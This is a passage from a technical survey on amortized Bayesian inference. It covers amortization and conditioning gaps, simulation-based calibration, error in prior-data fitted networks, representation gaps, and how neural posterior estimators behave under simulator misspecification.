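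In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes over time and each observation is a noisy reading of it. Two identical observations can require different approximate posteriors for the hidden state because the observations around them differ. Margossian and Blei constructed cases where no function that takes only part of the sequence as input could give the best approximation at every step.

For an intermediate model, the network needed only the current and previous observations to close the gap. With both, a network with four units in each hidden layer closed it, but one with 20 units could not do so with the current observation alone.

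Training may fail to find a suitable function even when one exists. In a nonlinear example, four units were enough, but runs with some random seeds had not converged after 20,000 iterations. Margossian and Blei suggest running a few steps of per-instance optimization from the network's answer. If the answer improves, the network may not be flexible enough, though slow progress can hide a gap. This check requires a likelihood, so it can't be used with most of the simulators NPE was designed for. Their theory concerns the observations used for fitting, and they leave accuracy on held-out data as an open question.

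### A network denied part of the evidence

Withholding some of the evidence from an inference network causes an error whose form we can calculate in advance. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, studied networks that estimate the current state of a sequence from past observations only, although the model's posterior also depends on later ones. Such a network must give the same estimate for all sequences with the same past. Bayer and colleagues call the resulting loss the conditioning gap, and neither a larger network nor a richer variational family can remove it.

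Write C for the evidence that the network receives and M for the missing evidence. The correct answer without M is the average of the full posteriors p(z | C, M) over the possible values of M. Maximizing the ELBO leads instead to

q(z | C) ∝ exp(E[log p(z | C, M)]), where M ~ p(M | C)

This averages the log densities, so it behaves like a product. If one plausible value of M makes some z nearly impossible, the shared answer gives that z almost no probability, even if other values of M make it likely. Suppose the full posterior is equally likely to be a narrow Gaussian centred on −3 or one centred on 3. The correct answer then has peaks at −3 and 3, but the shared answer has a single narrow peak at 0, where both full posteriors put almost no probability.

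Bayer and colleagues also give an example in which the network receives no evidence at all. The prior is N(0, 1), and the full posterior given x is N(0.95x, 0.1). Without x, the correct answer is simply the prior. Their formula gives N(0, 0.1), so the network is as certain as if it had seen everything, and its 90% interval would contain the true value only about 40% of the time. (They print an even smaller variance, but 0.1 is what follows from the model as they state it.)

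In their experiments, this also damaged the models that trained alongside the networks. When they presented MNIST digits one row at a time, a model whose network received only the rows so far reached a test ELBO of −98.99 nats, compared with −88.45 for one whose network received the whole image. The first few rows of a 3, an 8 and a 9 can look alike, so the later rows are highly informative. On traffic speeds near Seattle, a model whose network received a short stretch of future data at the start of each sequence did as well on test data as one whose network received the full sequence. The gap disappears when the missing evidence adds no information about the hidden state.

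The overconfidence depends on the direction of the KL divergence. NPE's loss is lowest at the correct posterior given the network's input, so an NPE network that received no data would learn the prior, N(0, 1). NPE therefore does not share this error on data like its training data. For a VAE, however, the conditioning gap is a clear case of a patterned error, since separately trained networks with the same missing input should all converge to the same compromise.

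### Beyond variational autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret neural networks, amortize a related problem. They represent a vector of a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The older method, sparse coding, searches for the best combination for each vector. Both methods produce a single list of coefficients rather than a posterior. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that a sparse autoencoder's encoder loses some precision by computing the combination in one pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the gap for this setting and notes that the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, may miss better combinations.

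*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders, which amortize inference, with per-instance search on data with known coefficients. Given enough measurements, per-instance search recovered the coefficients almost perfectly, while the autoencoders levelled off at scores between 0.2 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Further tests showed that most of the autoencoders' error came from the learned dictionary rather than the encoder, so the difference in scores overstates the amortization gap. To isolate the effect of amortization, both methods must use the same dictionary, just as Cremer and colleagues' linear encoders all shared one frozen decoder.

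In other cases the architecture clearly causes the gap. A neural process is a network that infers a function from a set of n example points, and it often averages its encodings of the points. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) proves that, in a one-dimensional case, this averaging leaves a gap in the variance that shrinks as 1/n. If the network also averages products of the encoded features, the gap shrinks as 1/n², because those products contain the information needed for the correct variance. In experiments, the fitted rates were n^−0.81 and n^−1.75, respectively.

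Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, made a much broader comparison. Their network takes a description of a statistical model along with the data and returns a Gaussian posterior in about 15 milliseconds. They trained it on simulated problems with up to 16 parameters and 256 observations, then compared its posteriors with Gaussians fitted separately to each problem by variational inference.

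One of their measures is the efficiency of importance sampling. They draw parameter values from the Gaussian and weight each one by the ratio of its exact posterior density to its density under the Gaussian. If the Gaussian matches the posterior, all weights are equal and the efficiency is 1.

| Type of problem | Parameters | Observations | Network | Fitted to each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
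| One type of likelihood | 4 | 256 | 0.954 | 0.976 |
| One type of likelihood | 8 | 64 | 0.836 | 0.839 |
| One type of likelihood | 16 | 1 | 0.473 | 0.477 |
| Mixed likelihoods | 16 | 8 | 0.320 | 0.398 |
| Mixed likelihoods | 16 | 32 | 0.247 | 0.481 |

The network nearly matches the separate fits when all observations have the same type of likelihood. With mixed likelihoods and 32 observations, it is about half as efficient, although its training included such mixtures. These differences are not pure amortization gaps, because the network was trained with the NPE direction of the KL divergence while the separate fits used the opposite direction, and the network's Gaussians had a more restricted form.

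Ko and Domke also tested the network outside its training range. Its 90% intervals contained the true values 87.5% of the time within that range and 91% of the time modestly beyond it, with 320 to 400 observations. Coverage fell to 57% with 384 to 1,024 observations and to 74% with 24 to 64 parameters, so the network was overconfident on these larger problems.

Importance sampling corrected much of the error when only the number of observations was too large. In a separate test with 400 or 512 observations, it reduced the average distance from the reference posterior from 0.027 to 0.0013, slightly better than a much slower MCMC run achieved. With too many parameters, it improved the means but made the covariances worse. The correction requires that the network's Gaussian cover the right region and that the likelihood can be computed.

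Apart from these last tests, nearly all the measurements are averages over inputs like those in training, and an average can hide serious failures. The average gap on MNIST would still be 1.34 nats if ten of the 1,000 images had gaps of 134 nats and the rest had none. Cremer and colleagues plotted a few individual posteriors from a small VAE, and for one training image the encoder's Gaussian barely overlapped the true posterior. A gap in nats can also be the same size whether the network's estimate is too high or too low, so even a large gap does not show whether the errors follow a pattern.

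## Tests on data from the training simulator

Without a usable likelihood, researchers cannot measure an NPE network's amortization gap in nats, but they can still test the network on new simulations. If the simulator is right, the results also apply to real data. They are therefore the baseline for judging failures on less familiar observations.

### Coverage and ranks

Expected coverage is coverage averaged over simulated pairs (θ, x). The 90% region is usually the smallest one that holds 90% of the network's probability. One test pair shows very little, since even the exact posterior's 90% regions miss the true θ one time in ten.

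Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a test that covers every level at once. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) has four steps:

1. Draw a true parameter θ* from the prior and simulate data x from it.
2. Draw L samples from the network's posterior for x.
3. Count how many of the samples are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank of θ*, and it lies between 0 and L.
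4. Repeat this many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

θ* is a sample from the exact posterior for x, as the derivation of the NPE loss showed. If the network's posterior is exact too, θ* and the L samples all come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the network's posteriors are too narrow, θ* often falls below or above all L samples, which produces a peak at each end of the histogram. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and posteriors that are shifted too low make high ranks more common.

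An exact posterior must pass both the coverage test and SBC, but an inaccurate one can pass them too. Both tests average over x, so intervals that are too narrow for some data can offset intervals that are too wide for others. A network that always returns the prior also passes both tests, because θ* and the samples then all come from the prior.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that the problem with the prior comes from what researchers choose to rank. It proves that quantities that depend on both the data and the parameters can, in principle, reveal any mismatch. For the earlier instrument, with prior N(0, 1) and noise variance 1, one such quantity is the distance between θ and the reading x. If the network returns the prior, the true θ is closer to x than a sample from the network is about 70% of the time, instead of the expected 50%, so the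 ranks pile up at the low end.

A failed test does not show how large the error is. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) trained networks on 10,000 simulations of a falling feather to infer the strength of gravity and the feather's drag from its fall times. One network used NPE, and another used neural ratio estimation (NRE), which trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones and converts its output into a posterior. With 1,000 test simulations, SBC rejected the NPE network (p = 0.000033) but not the NRE network (p = 0.22).

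The NPE network was more accurate than the NRE network, even though only NPE failed the test. NPE gave the true parameters an average log density of 1.55, compared with 0.90 for NRE. The entropy term in the loss is the same for both, so NPE's average KL divergence from the exact posterior was about 0.65 nats lower.

### The benchmark of 2021

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) measured expected coverage on seven simulators, including models of a queue, an epidemic, predators and prey, and colliding black holes. They were mainly concerned about overconfidence, because a region that is too small can lead scientists to reject a true parameter value, while one that is too large only leaves them with more values to consider.

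They tested two amortized methods, NPE and NRE, and several methods that work on one observation at a time, including two forms of ABC and three sequential neural methods. A sequential method trains in rounds, and each round simulates mainly from parameters that are plausible for the chosen observation under the previous round's posterior.

The number of simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072. For each amortized method and number of simulations, Hermans and colleagues trained five networks and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations. For the non-amortized methods, they had to repeat the whole procedure for each of 300 observations. The evaluation took about 200 days of processor time for an amortized method and 2,800 for a non-amortized one. They could not test the non-amortized methods on the two astronomy simulators that required the most computation.

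Every method was overconfident on at least one simulator, so none is safe by design. The problem was usually worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee adequate coverage. These results do not show that most posteriors were badly wrong, because the criterion counts even small shortfalls in coverage.

The amortized methods tended to be less overconfident than the non-amortized ones. Hermans and colleagues suggest that errors in sequential methods can build on each other, because if one round wrongly excludes some parameters, the next round produces few simulations that could correct the mistake. So amortization was not the main cause of overconfidence in these tests.

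Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than single networks had on average, although some ensembles were still overconfident. Averaging widens the posterior when the networks' means differ, because the variance of the averaged posterior is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their means. If five Gaussians each have variance 1 and their means scatter with variance 0.5, the averaged posterior has variance 1.5.

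The benchmark is somewhat dated. Delaunoy points out that its first version came out in 2021, before researchers adopted diffusion models for this kind of inference. Most of its networks were also small, with three hidden layers of 64 or 128 units in the part that processes the data.

### Where a deployed network's error comes from

Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) can train on far more simulations. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) examines how close they come to exact inference. The dataset a PFN receives is its context. The exact prediction for a new row is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all possible labelling rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

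Hülskamp and colleagues compare a PFN with an oracle that knows the true labelling rule, or task. They split the PFN's extra loss on real tasks into five terms:

extra loss = coverage + λ × (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Here λ is the share of real tasks, with their context sizes, that reweighting the training prior could produce. The remaining share, 1 − λ, has probability zero under that prior.

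- Coverage error is the average KL divergence from the real task to the closest task that the prior can generate. It has nothing to do with the coverage of credible regions.
- Amortization error is the average KL divergence from the exact predictive distribution to the network's output, on data from the training prior.
- Context error is the loss that even exact Bayesian inference suffers because a finite dataset leaves the task uncertain.
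- Transport error is the change in average loss when real tasks occur with different frequencies than training tasks. It is negative if the real tasks happen to be ones on which the network does well.
- Off-support error is the network's extra loss, relative to the closest task in the prior, on cases that the prior cannot generate. It is negative if the network generalizes better than that closest task would.

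As an example of transport error, suppose the network's extra loss is 1 nat on a rare 1% of training tasks and 0.01 nats on the rest. The average extra loss on training data is about 0.02 nats. If half of the real tasks are of the rare kind, the average rises to about 0.5 nats, and transport error accounts for nearly all of that loss.

Pretraining targets only the amortization term. That term is an average over the training prior, so a network's mistakes on unusual real datasets mostly count as transport or off-support error. Measuring these two errors for PFNs is an open problem.

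### What disagreement between networks reveals

The exact predictive distribution is unknown for the priors that leading PFNs use. One can still train several networks separately and compare their answers. Let p be the exact distribution for some input, q₁ to q_K the outputs of K networks, and q̄ their average. Then

(1/K) Σ KL(p ‖ q_k) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + Δ

Δ = E[log q̄(y) − (1/K) Σ log q_k(y)], where y ~ p

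This follows from writing out each KL divergence, since the log p terms cancel. Δ is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, and it is zero only if the networks agree. Averaged over the training prior, the left side is the mean amortization error of the networks. The first term on the right is the shared error, which remains after averaging the networks, and Δ is the removable error.

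Suppose the exact probability of a label is 0.9. If two networks return 0.95 and 0.75, their mean error is 0.047 nats. Averaging their outputs gives 0.85, which has an error of 0.011 nats, so averaging removes 0.036 nats. If both networks instead return 0.6, their mean error is 0.226 nats, almost five times as large, and averaging removes none of it.

Disagreement depends only on how the networks' outputs differ, so it does not detect an error they all share. In the officer puzzle, networks that all used the share of defectors would agree on 0.71 when the correct answer is 0.994. The removable error can be estimated without knowing p, by measuring how much averaging improves predictions on simulated data. Estimating the shared error requires a reference such as MCMC. With only a few networks, the shared error also includes random error that averaging has not cancelled, so some of it may not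 be common to every network.

### Comparison with MCMC

Hülskamp and colleagues built a prior for which MCMC was feasible. The features came from either a Gaussian or the generator used to train TabICL, and a small random neural network with two hidden layers assigned yes-or-no labels. They trained PFNs on this prior and compared them with a reference made from 24 long MCMC chains per task. Using more than about 12 chains barely improved the reference.

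MCMC predicted only slightly better than the PFNs, and the difference was largest at context sizes that were uncommon in training. Drawing the sizes of the training tables uniformly left a visible gap for small contexts, while favoring small tables moved the gap to large contexts.

The worst 10% of inputs contributed 60–66% of the total KL divergence with 64 rows of context, and over 80% with 1,024 rows or more. The worst 10% of tasks contributed at most a third. The network was therefore less accurate on particular rows within many tasks, rather than on a few entire tasks. Most of these rows were near the boundary where the predicted label changes.

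MCMC is also least certain near that boundary, but its error does not explain the whole difference. With 4,096 rows, the PFN was 5.5 times as far from the reference as a single chain was. For more than a third of inputs, its prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains. These figures are for training on uniformly distributed table sizes, and both were about twice as large when training favored small tables.

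Yet the same PFN was well calibrated on average. This is a practical example of the limit of calibration tests, because measuring its overall calibration would not have revealed how often its predictions differed from the exact ones.

Hülskamp and colleagues also tested unusual features while keeping the model correct. They multiplied Gaussian features by 1.5, 2 or 3 and generated the labels from the same random networks as before. The correct answer is still the posterior predictive distribution under the training prior, so any additional gap comes from the PFN (or from the MCMC approximation). For all contexts of 64 rows or more, the gap grew with the size of the features. It also depended more on the training distribution of table sizes, which had mattered little with ordinary features. This is consistent with the PFN receiving only a weak training signal on rare inputs.

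In a regression version, the gap at intermediate context sizes came almost entirely from tasks with little noise, where the posterior narrows quickly as data arrive. On these tasks, the PFN's median was further from the true function than the MCMC median. Its predictive distribution was also wider than MCMC's, so the network was not simply overconfident.

### More data, larger networks and ensembles

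For realistic priors, Hülskamp and colleagues divided amortization error by cause. Estimation error comes from training on a finite number of datasets, M, approximation error from the limits of the architecture, and optimization error from training that does not find the best weights. To gauge estimation error, they compared networks trained on different numbers of datasets with a reference network trained on many more.

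Estimation error fell roughly as 1/M, as theory predicts, with fitted exponents between 0.86 and 1.14 and a total reduction of 30- to 50-fold. The share of cases in which two networks chose different labels fell quickly at first, then more slowly beyond about 10,000 datasets. From that point, it fell from 9.1% to 7.6% for TabICLv2, the second version of TabICL, and from 6.7% to 3.7% for nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN.

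These percentages come from real datasets in the TabArena benchmark, but the pattern was the same on simulated data. For TabICLv2, more data clearly did little to make the networks agree. The evidence for this is weaker with nanoTabPFN, where disagreement almost halved.

Predictions differed somewhat less among larger networks. The table shows results for four sizes of TabICLv2, with 1,000 rows of context for the real data. The last column gives the relative improvement in log predictive density from using an ensemble instead of its average member.

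| Parameters | Disagreement on simulated data | Disagreement on real data | Gain from ensemble on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 9.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 million | 9.2% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| 7.5 million | – | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| 9 million | 8.2% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

The ensembles had eight members, except at the largest size, where they had four. Having fewer members accounts for only part of the smaller gain at that size, because in a separate test four members achieved about 85% of the gain from eight.

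Hülskamp and colleagues also trained eight full-size networks with 27.5 million parameters each. The ensemble did better than its average member on all 38 classification datasets and all 13 regression datasets in TabArena. On a larger collection of 170 classification datasets, the gain was 0.8% after each of three training stages, even though the individual networks kept improving. Ensembles helped at every size, but less in the largest models.

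On real data, such gains do not measure amortization error alone, because training does not constrain how networks behave on tasks outside the prior. The median divergence between the full-size networks' predictions was 0.0043 nats on datasets outside the training range or with shifted test data, compared with 0.0011 on datasets within the range.

The gains from averaging also came from a small share of inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues think these are probably inputs that are rare under the prior, which would explain why more training barely helps. The tests with unusual context sizes and enlarged features support this. The concentration near decision boundaries is less clear evidence, because a row can be hard to classify without being rare.

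### Parameters that the network never learns

An NPE network can also fail to learn something that appears often in its training data. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, trace some of these failures to the connection between the summary network and the density estimator. They call the information lost in the summary a representation gap. If the density estimator is ideal, the gap equals I(θ; x) − I(θ; s(x)), where I is mutual information and s(x) is the summary.

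Suppose that early in training the summary carries information about some parameters, θ₁, but almost none about the others, θ₂. The density estimator then does best by returning the prior for θ₂ and ignoring the uninformative part of the summary, s₂. By the chain rule, the training signal that could improve s₂ is

(∂ log q / ∂s₂) × (∂s₂ / ∂ψ)

where ψ stands for the weights of the summary network. The first factor is zero if the density estimator ignores s₂. So s₂ remains uninformative because the estimator ignores it, and the estimator ignores it because it is uninformative. In practice the signal is usually very small rather than exactly zero, so training can escape, but only slowly. Noise from the parameters that the network is already learning can easily hide the signal.

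When the network's summary contains little information about θ₂, the posterior for θ₂ is systematically too wide and too close to the prior, even on ordinary data. Coverage tests may not detect this error, because the posterior is correct given that summary. Comparing networks may not detect it either, because if all of them have failed to learn about the same parameter, they all return its prior and therefore agree.

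To find such gaps, Olischläger and colleagues look for the combination of parameters that the summary preserves worst. They measure this combination's correlation with the best linear combination of the summary's entries, using posterior means from a reference method as the target where they can. A correlation near 1 means the summary preserves every direction in parameter space. To close the gaps, they add a second loss that trains part of the summary, or a small network that takes the summary as input, to predict the posterior mean. This gives the summary network a direct training signal even when the density estimator doesn't use its output.

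One test used ten observations from a Gaussian with 64 unknown means. The sample averages contain all the relevant information, yet ordinary training left entire directions in parameter space unlearned even with 100,000 simulations. The additional loss fixed this. In a model of human decisions and brain signals, the estimated posteriors for two parameters stayed about as wide as the prior for thousands of training steps, and runs with different random seeds began to learn them at different times. With the additional loss, the network learned both parameters almost immediately.

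The method also helped with images of gravitational lenses, which have 17 parameters. The lowest correlation was 0.61 with one type of density estimator and 0.73 with another, and the method raised both to at least 0.87. It also improved calibration. But it gave no consistent improvement in a model of gut bacteria spreading among mice. One of the four summary networks did worse than the rest with or without the additional loss, and Olischläger and colleagues attribute this to the network's architecture.

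## Controlled experiments with a wrong simulator

Researchers deliberately alter data to isolate the error that a network itself adds when its simulator is wrong. They use a model simple enough that they can still compute the nominal posterior.

### An irrelevant input far outside the training range

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) start with one unknown parameter θ with prior N(0, 25). The simulator draws 100 values from N(θ, 1) and returns only their mean m and standard deviation s. To create a mismatch, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 100 values before computing m and s.

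With σ = 2, the values have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so s is close to 2.24. In the simulations, s is close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The observed s is therefore about 17 standard deviations above the simulated mean. Even 100,000 simulations would rarely include an s much above 1.3.

Yet this strange number has no bearing on θ. The likelihood of the 100 values is proportional to exp(−Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/2), and the sum splits into two parts:

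Σ(yᵢ − θ)² = 100(m − θ)² + 99s²

The second part does not contain θ, so it multiplies the likelihood of every θ by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. The exact posterior is a Gaussian centred almost exactly on m, with a standard deviation of 0.1, whether s is 1 or 2.24, so a network that had learned to ignore s would still give the correct posterior.

Cannon and colleagues tested NPE, neural likelihood estimation (NLE) and neural ratio estimation (NRE). All three came close to the exact posterior on unaltered data and got much worse as σ increased. At σ = 2, all three were badly wrong in different ways, and the NPE and NLE posteriors did not overlap.

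The exact posterior is also too narrow here. The noise gives m a standard deviation of 0.22 around θ instead of 0.1, so the exact 95% intervals contain the true θ only about 62% of the time. But the noise averages to zero, so the pseudo-true parameter is still the true θ, and the exact posterior is not biased.

Suppose a network centres its posterior on m + c(s − 1) with c = 0.2, when c should be zero. In training, s is so close to 1 that this error adds only 0.01 nats to the loss. At s = 2.24, the same error moves the posterior by 0.25, which is 2.5 posterior standard deviations. With c = −0.2, the added loss in training is the same, but the posterior moves the other way. Real networks need not extrapolate in a straight line, so their errors can be larger.

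Cannon and colleagues also trained the methods with different random seeds. Accuracy always fell by a similar amount, but the way each network went wrong was "unpredictable", so they saw no way to correct the error by modelling the bias. They give no figures for the separate runs, so this is a qualitative observation about one toy problem.

In another version, the methods received the 100 raw values instead of m and s, and every method did better. Cannon and colleagues suspect that s acts as noise in the summarized version. A run with m alone would have tested this more directly. Another possible reason for the improvement is that the prior is so broad that each raw value is well within its usual range.

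More training data helped, although none of it came near s = 2.24. Cannon and colleagues marked NPE's results as unusable at three noise levels with 1,000 simulations, at one with 10,000, and at none with 100,000. Even with 100,000, coverage still got worse as the noise increased. In terms of the calculation above, more simulations may have brought c closer to zero.

### Three models at five levels of misspecification

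The main study used this Gaussian model and two others for which an exact or MCMC posterior was available. Cannon and colleagues simulated 50 observations from each model and altered them at five levels, from σ = 0 (no change) to σ = 4.

| Model | Unknown parameters | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | The mean of the distribution behind 100 draws | Noise with standard deviation σ on every draw |
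| Stochastic volatility | How quickly market volatility changes, and how often extreme returns occur | Returns on 16 of 100 days multiplied by 5σ |
| SLCP ("simple likelihood, complex posterior") | Five parameters that set the mean and covariance of four points in a plane | Noise with standard deviation of at least 100σ on every point |

The second alteration imitates a day in February 2018 when a widely traded index of market volatility jumped. The third is very large even at its lowest level, because the simulator's own points have a standard deviation of at most 9.

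When the simulator is wrong, even the exact posterior can fail the usual coverage test, so Cannon and colleagues defined coverage differently. For each altered observation, they drew values of θ from the exact posterior and counted how many fell inside the network's credible region. A network that reproduced the exact posterior would score 90% at the 90% level, however wrong the simulator was. A low score can mean that the network's posterior is too narrow or in the wrong place.

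On all three models, the networks' posteriors generally became more overconfident as σ rose, and coverage varied more from one posterior to the next. NRE was the most robust method on the Gaussian model at high noise levels. On the volatility model, no method was satisfactory at every noise level. Changing the number of layers or units, or the type of normalizing flow, did not qualitatively affect the results.

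Cannon and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, an ensemble of the kind Hermans and colleagues had tested, helped in most settings but did not prevent failure. On the Gaussian model, the ensemble was sometimes less conservative than its average member. Averaging cannot help much if every member is far from the exact posterior, because an average of narrow posteriors in the wrong places still puts little probability where the exact posterior is.

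The second remedy, sharpness-aware minimization, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Networks with such weights often do better on new data. On the Gaussian model, it helped NPE substantially but made NRE and NLE somewhat worse at high levels of noise. On SLCP, it helped NRE and NLE somewhat but didn't help NPE. On the volatility model, it made a noticeable difference only to NLE, which remained unusable.

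For comparison, they ran ABC with 100,000 simulations and kept the closest 1%. ABC was conservative at every level on the Gaussian model and only slightly overconfident at the highest level on SLCP. On the volatility model it was not conservative, probably because of bias. The Gaussian result makes sense because simulated values of s carry no information about θ. A strange s can make the choice of simulations less precise and widen the posterior, but it cannot shift the posterior to one side.

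These results suggest that amortizing the posterior is not the only cause of the failures, since NLE, which runs MCMC separately for each observation, also failed. All three neural methods rely on a learned function that has to give values for data unlike its training data. In *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) also found standard NPE unreliable under misspecification and proposed a robust version.

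### A distance between simulated and observed summaries

Cannon and colleagues chose the summaries by hand. Schmitt and colleagues studied networks that learn summaries, and used those summaries to detect misspecification before computing any posterior.

Their method adds a term to the NPE loss that pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard Gaussian distribution. After training, the user passes new simulations and the real data through the summary network and compares the two sets of summaries. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

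MMD² = E[κ(z, z′)] + E[κ(w, w′)] − 2E[κ(z, w)]

Here z and z′ are summaries of simulated datasets, w and w′ are summaries of observed ones, and κ is a similarity score that is highest when two vectors are equal. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel. If the observed summaries are far from the simulated ones, the last average is close to zero and the MMD is large.

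Some distance will appear by chance even when the model is right. To set a threshold, Schmitt and colleagues repeatedly simulate as many datasets as there are real ones and compute the MMD for each batch. An alarm at the 5% level means the real data are further away than 95% of these simulated batches.

### Two learned summaries or four

Schmitt and colleagues tested the method by estimating a two-dimensional mean from 100 points. The exact posterior depends only on the average of the points, so two summaries are enough. They trained one network with two summaries and another with four, then measured how far each network's posterior mean was from the exact one.

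| What is wrong | Two summaries | Four summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Detected, large errors | Detected, large errors |
| Scatter of the points, or contamination | Not detected, small errors | Detected, larger errors |

The errors under a wrong prior come almost entirely from the network. Suppose the training prior was N(0, 1) but the true means cluster around 5. With 100 points, the exact posterior mean is only about 1% closer to zero than the sample average, so the wrong prior does little harm to exact inference. The network does worse because almost none of its training datasets had averages near 5.

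In the second row, the network that detects more also makes larger errors. To see why, suppose the points scatter with a variance of 20 instead of 1. Across datasets, the variance of their average rises only from 1.01 to 1.2. If the two summaries encode just the average, their distribution barely changes, so the MMD stays low and the density estimator receives inputs like those it was trained on. Two extra summaries can encode other features, such as the scatter itself. Those features reveal the problem, but they also give the density estimator inputs unlike any it was trained on. The strange s in the example by Cannon and colleagues has the same effect, except that here the network has learned the irrelevant input by itself.

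The detector's loss may encourage this. It pushes four summaries to fill a four-dimensional Gaussian, which is hard to do with a smooth function of the two-dimensional average alone. The extra summaries are therefore likely to depend on something else in the data.

The two-summary network's small errors are measured against the nominal posterior, which can itself be badly wrong. With a variance of 20, the exact nominal posterior's 95% interval for each coordinate contains the true mean only about a third of the time. The network reproduces this overconfident posterior accurately, and its detector flags nothing.

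In an even simpler case from Schmitt and colleagues, a model assumes that two measurements of the same quantity each have a variance of 2, but the real variances are 1 and 3. The variance of the average is 1 either way, so a network that keeps only the average cannot detect the mismatch, though one that keeps both measurements could.

So the number of summaries involves a trade-off, at least in this task. Kühmichel and colleagues advise users of their software to choose at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters. With two means to estimate, that is at least four to eight summaries, which favors detection but may make the posterior more fragile when the simulator is wrong.

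*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) repeats the Gaussian task with ordinary NPE and with a pretrained network for tabular data. Both got worse as misspecification grew, more so when the prior was wrong than when the likelihood was wrong. However, the scores use the posterior for well-specified data as the reference, so they combine the network's error with the model's.

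The failure may lie more in the density estimator than in the summary network. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) describes a test on a radio signal simulator that used learned summaries in a method combining ABC with MCMC. This refinement made simulations from the posterior match the observed signals much better, and the paper suggests that summary networks generalize better than density estimators under misspecification. The evidence is indirect, because a posterior whose simulations match the data better is not necessarily closer to the nominal posterior.

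### Reaction times with 10% contamination

Schmitt and colleagues also tested the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use in practice. In this model, a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The five parameters are the average speed of accumulation and the threshold in each of two experimental conditions, plus a fixed delay t₀ for everything other than deciding. The likelihood is available, so MCMC can sample from the nominal posterior.

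They simulated 100 datasets and replaced 10% of the reaction times in each with fast guesses, very slow responses that mimic mind wandering, or a mixture of both. They then used the MMD to compare 4,000 samples from the network's posterior with 4,000 from MCMC. The table therefore has two MMDs, one between posteriors and one between summaries, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Contamination | Distance from the MCMC posterior | Distance between summaries |
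|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 [0.13, 0.56] | 0.45 [0.42, 0.52] |
| Slow responses | 0.55 [0.23, 1.01] | 1.18 [1.13, 1.26] |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 [0.83, 3.18] | 2.33 [2.19, 2.43] |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 [1.44, 3.40] | 2.68 [2.61, 2.74] |

Without contamination, the two posteriors match almost perfectly. Fast guesses increase the distance between them about tenfold. Slow responses roughly double it, and the intervals overlap with those for clean data. The posterior distance and the summary distance rank the four conditions in the same order, which led Schmitt and colleagues to propose the summary distance as a stand-in for the unknown posterior error.

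Fast guesses probably do more damage because the model rules out any response faster than t₀. A single very quick guess therefore forces the exact posterior towards small values of t₀, however slow the other responses are. The network does not strictly enforce this limit, and none of its training datasets contained a few responses that were much too fast for the rest. The exact posterior may be a poor estimate of the person's real delay in this case, so a large distance from MCMC does not show that the network is further from the truth.

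### What the summary distance misses

Another experiment by Schmitt and colleagues casts some doubt on the summary distance as a measure of error. Their simulator was a pretrained network that draws handwritten digits from 20 style parameters, and they trained an NPE network to recover those parameters from the image. The NPE network trained only on the digits 0 to 4, with a narrow range of styles. This table shows the results for a version of the NPE network that also received the digit's label.

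| Test images | Distance between summaries | Error in style |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4, familiar styles | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Digits 0–4, extreme styles | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Digit 9 | 2.47 | 0.69 |
| Digit 6 | 2.25 | 1.22 |

The distance rose in every unfamiliar case, so it worked as a warning. But extreme styles led to a larger error than the digit 9, even though their distance was about 15 times smaller. These errors are measured against the true style rather than the nominal posterior, so they include some uncertainty that would remain even with exact inference. Still, the distance seems to be a better indicator of whether data are unusual than of how wrong the posterior is.

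The alarm is also less reliable with few datasets. Schmitt and colleagues tested it on data simulated from three wrong versions of an epidemic model. With five time series, it detected each version almost every time. With one series, it detected the version without public-health interventions 99.8% of the time, the version without reporting errors and delays 79%, and the version without a stage for undetected carriers 63%.

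They then applied the test to Germany's COVID-19 figures for March and April 2020. It detected no misspecification, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion seems too strong for a single time series, since the test would fail to detect a missing carrier stage more than a third of the time.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* uses a related MMD test to decide whether to correct an observation's summaries. In a Gaussian experiment, the test often failed to detect weak contamination, so the affected summaries went uncorrected.

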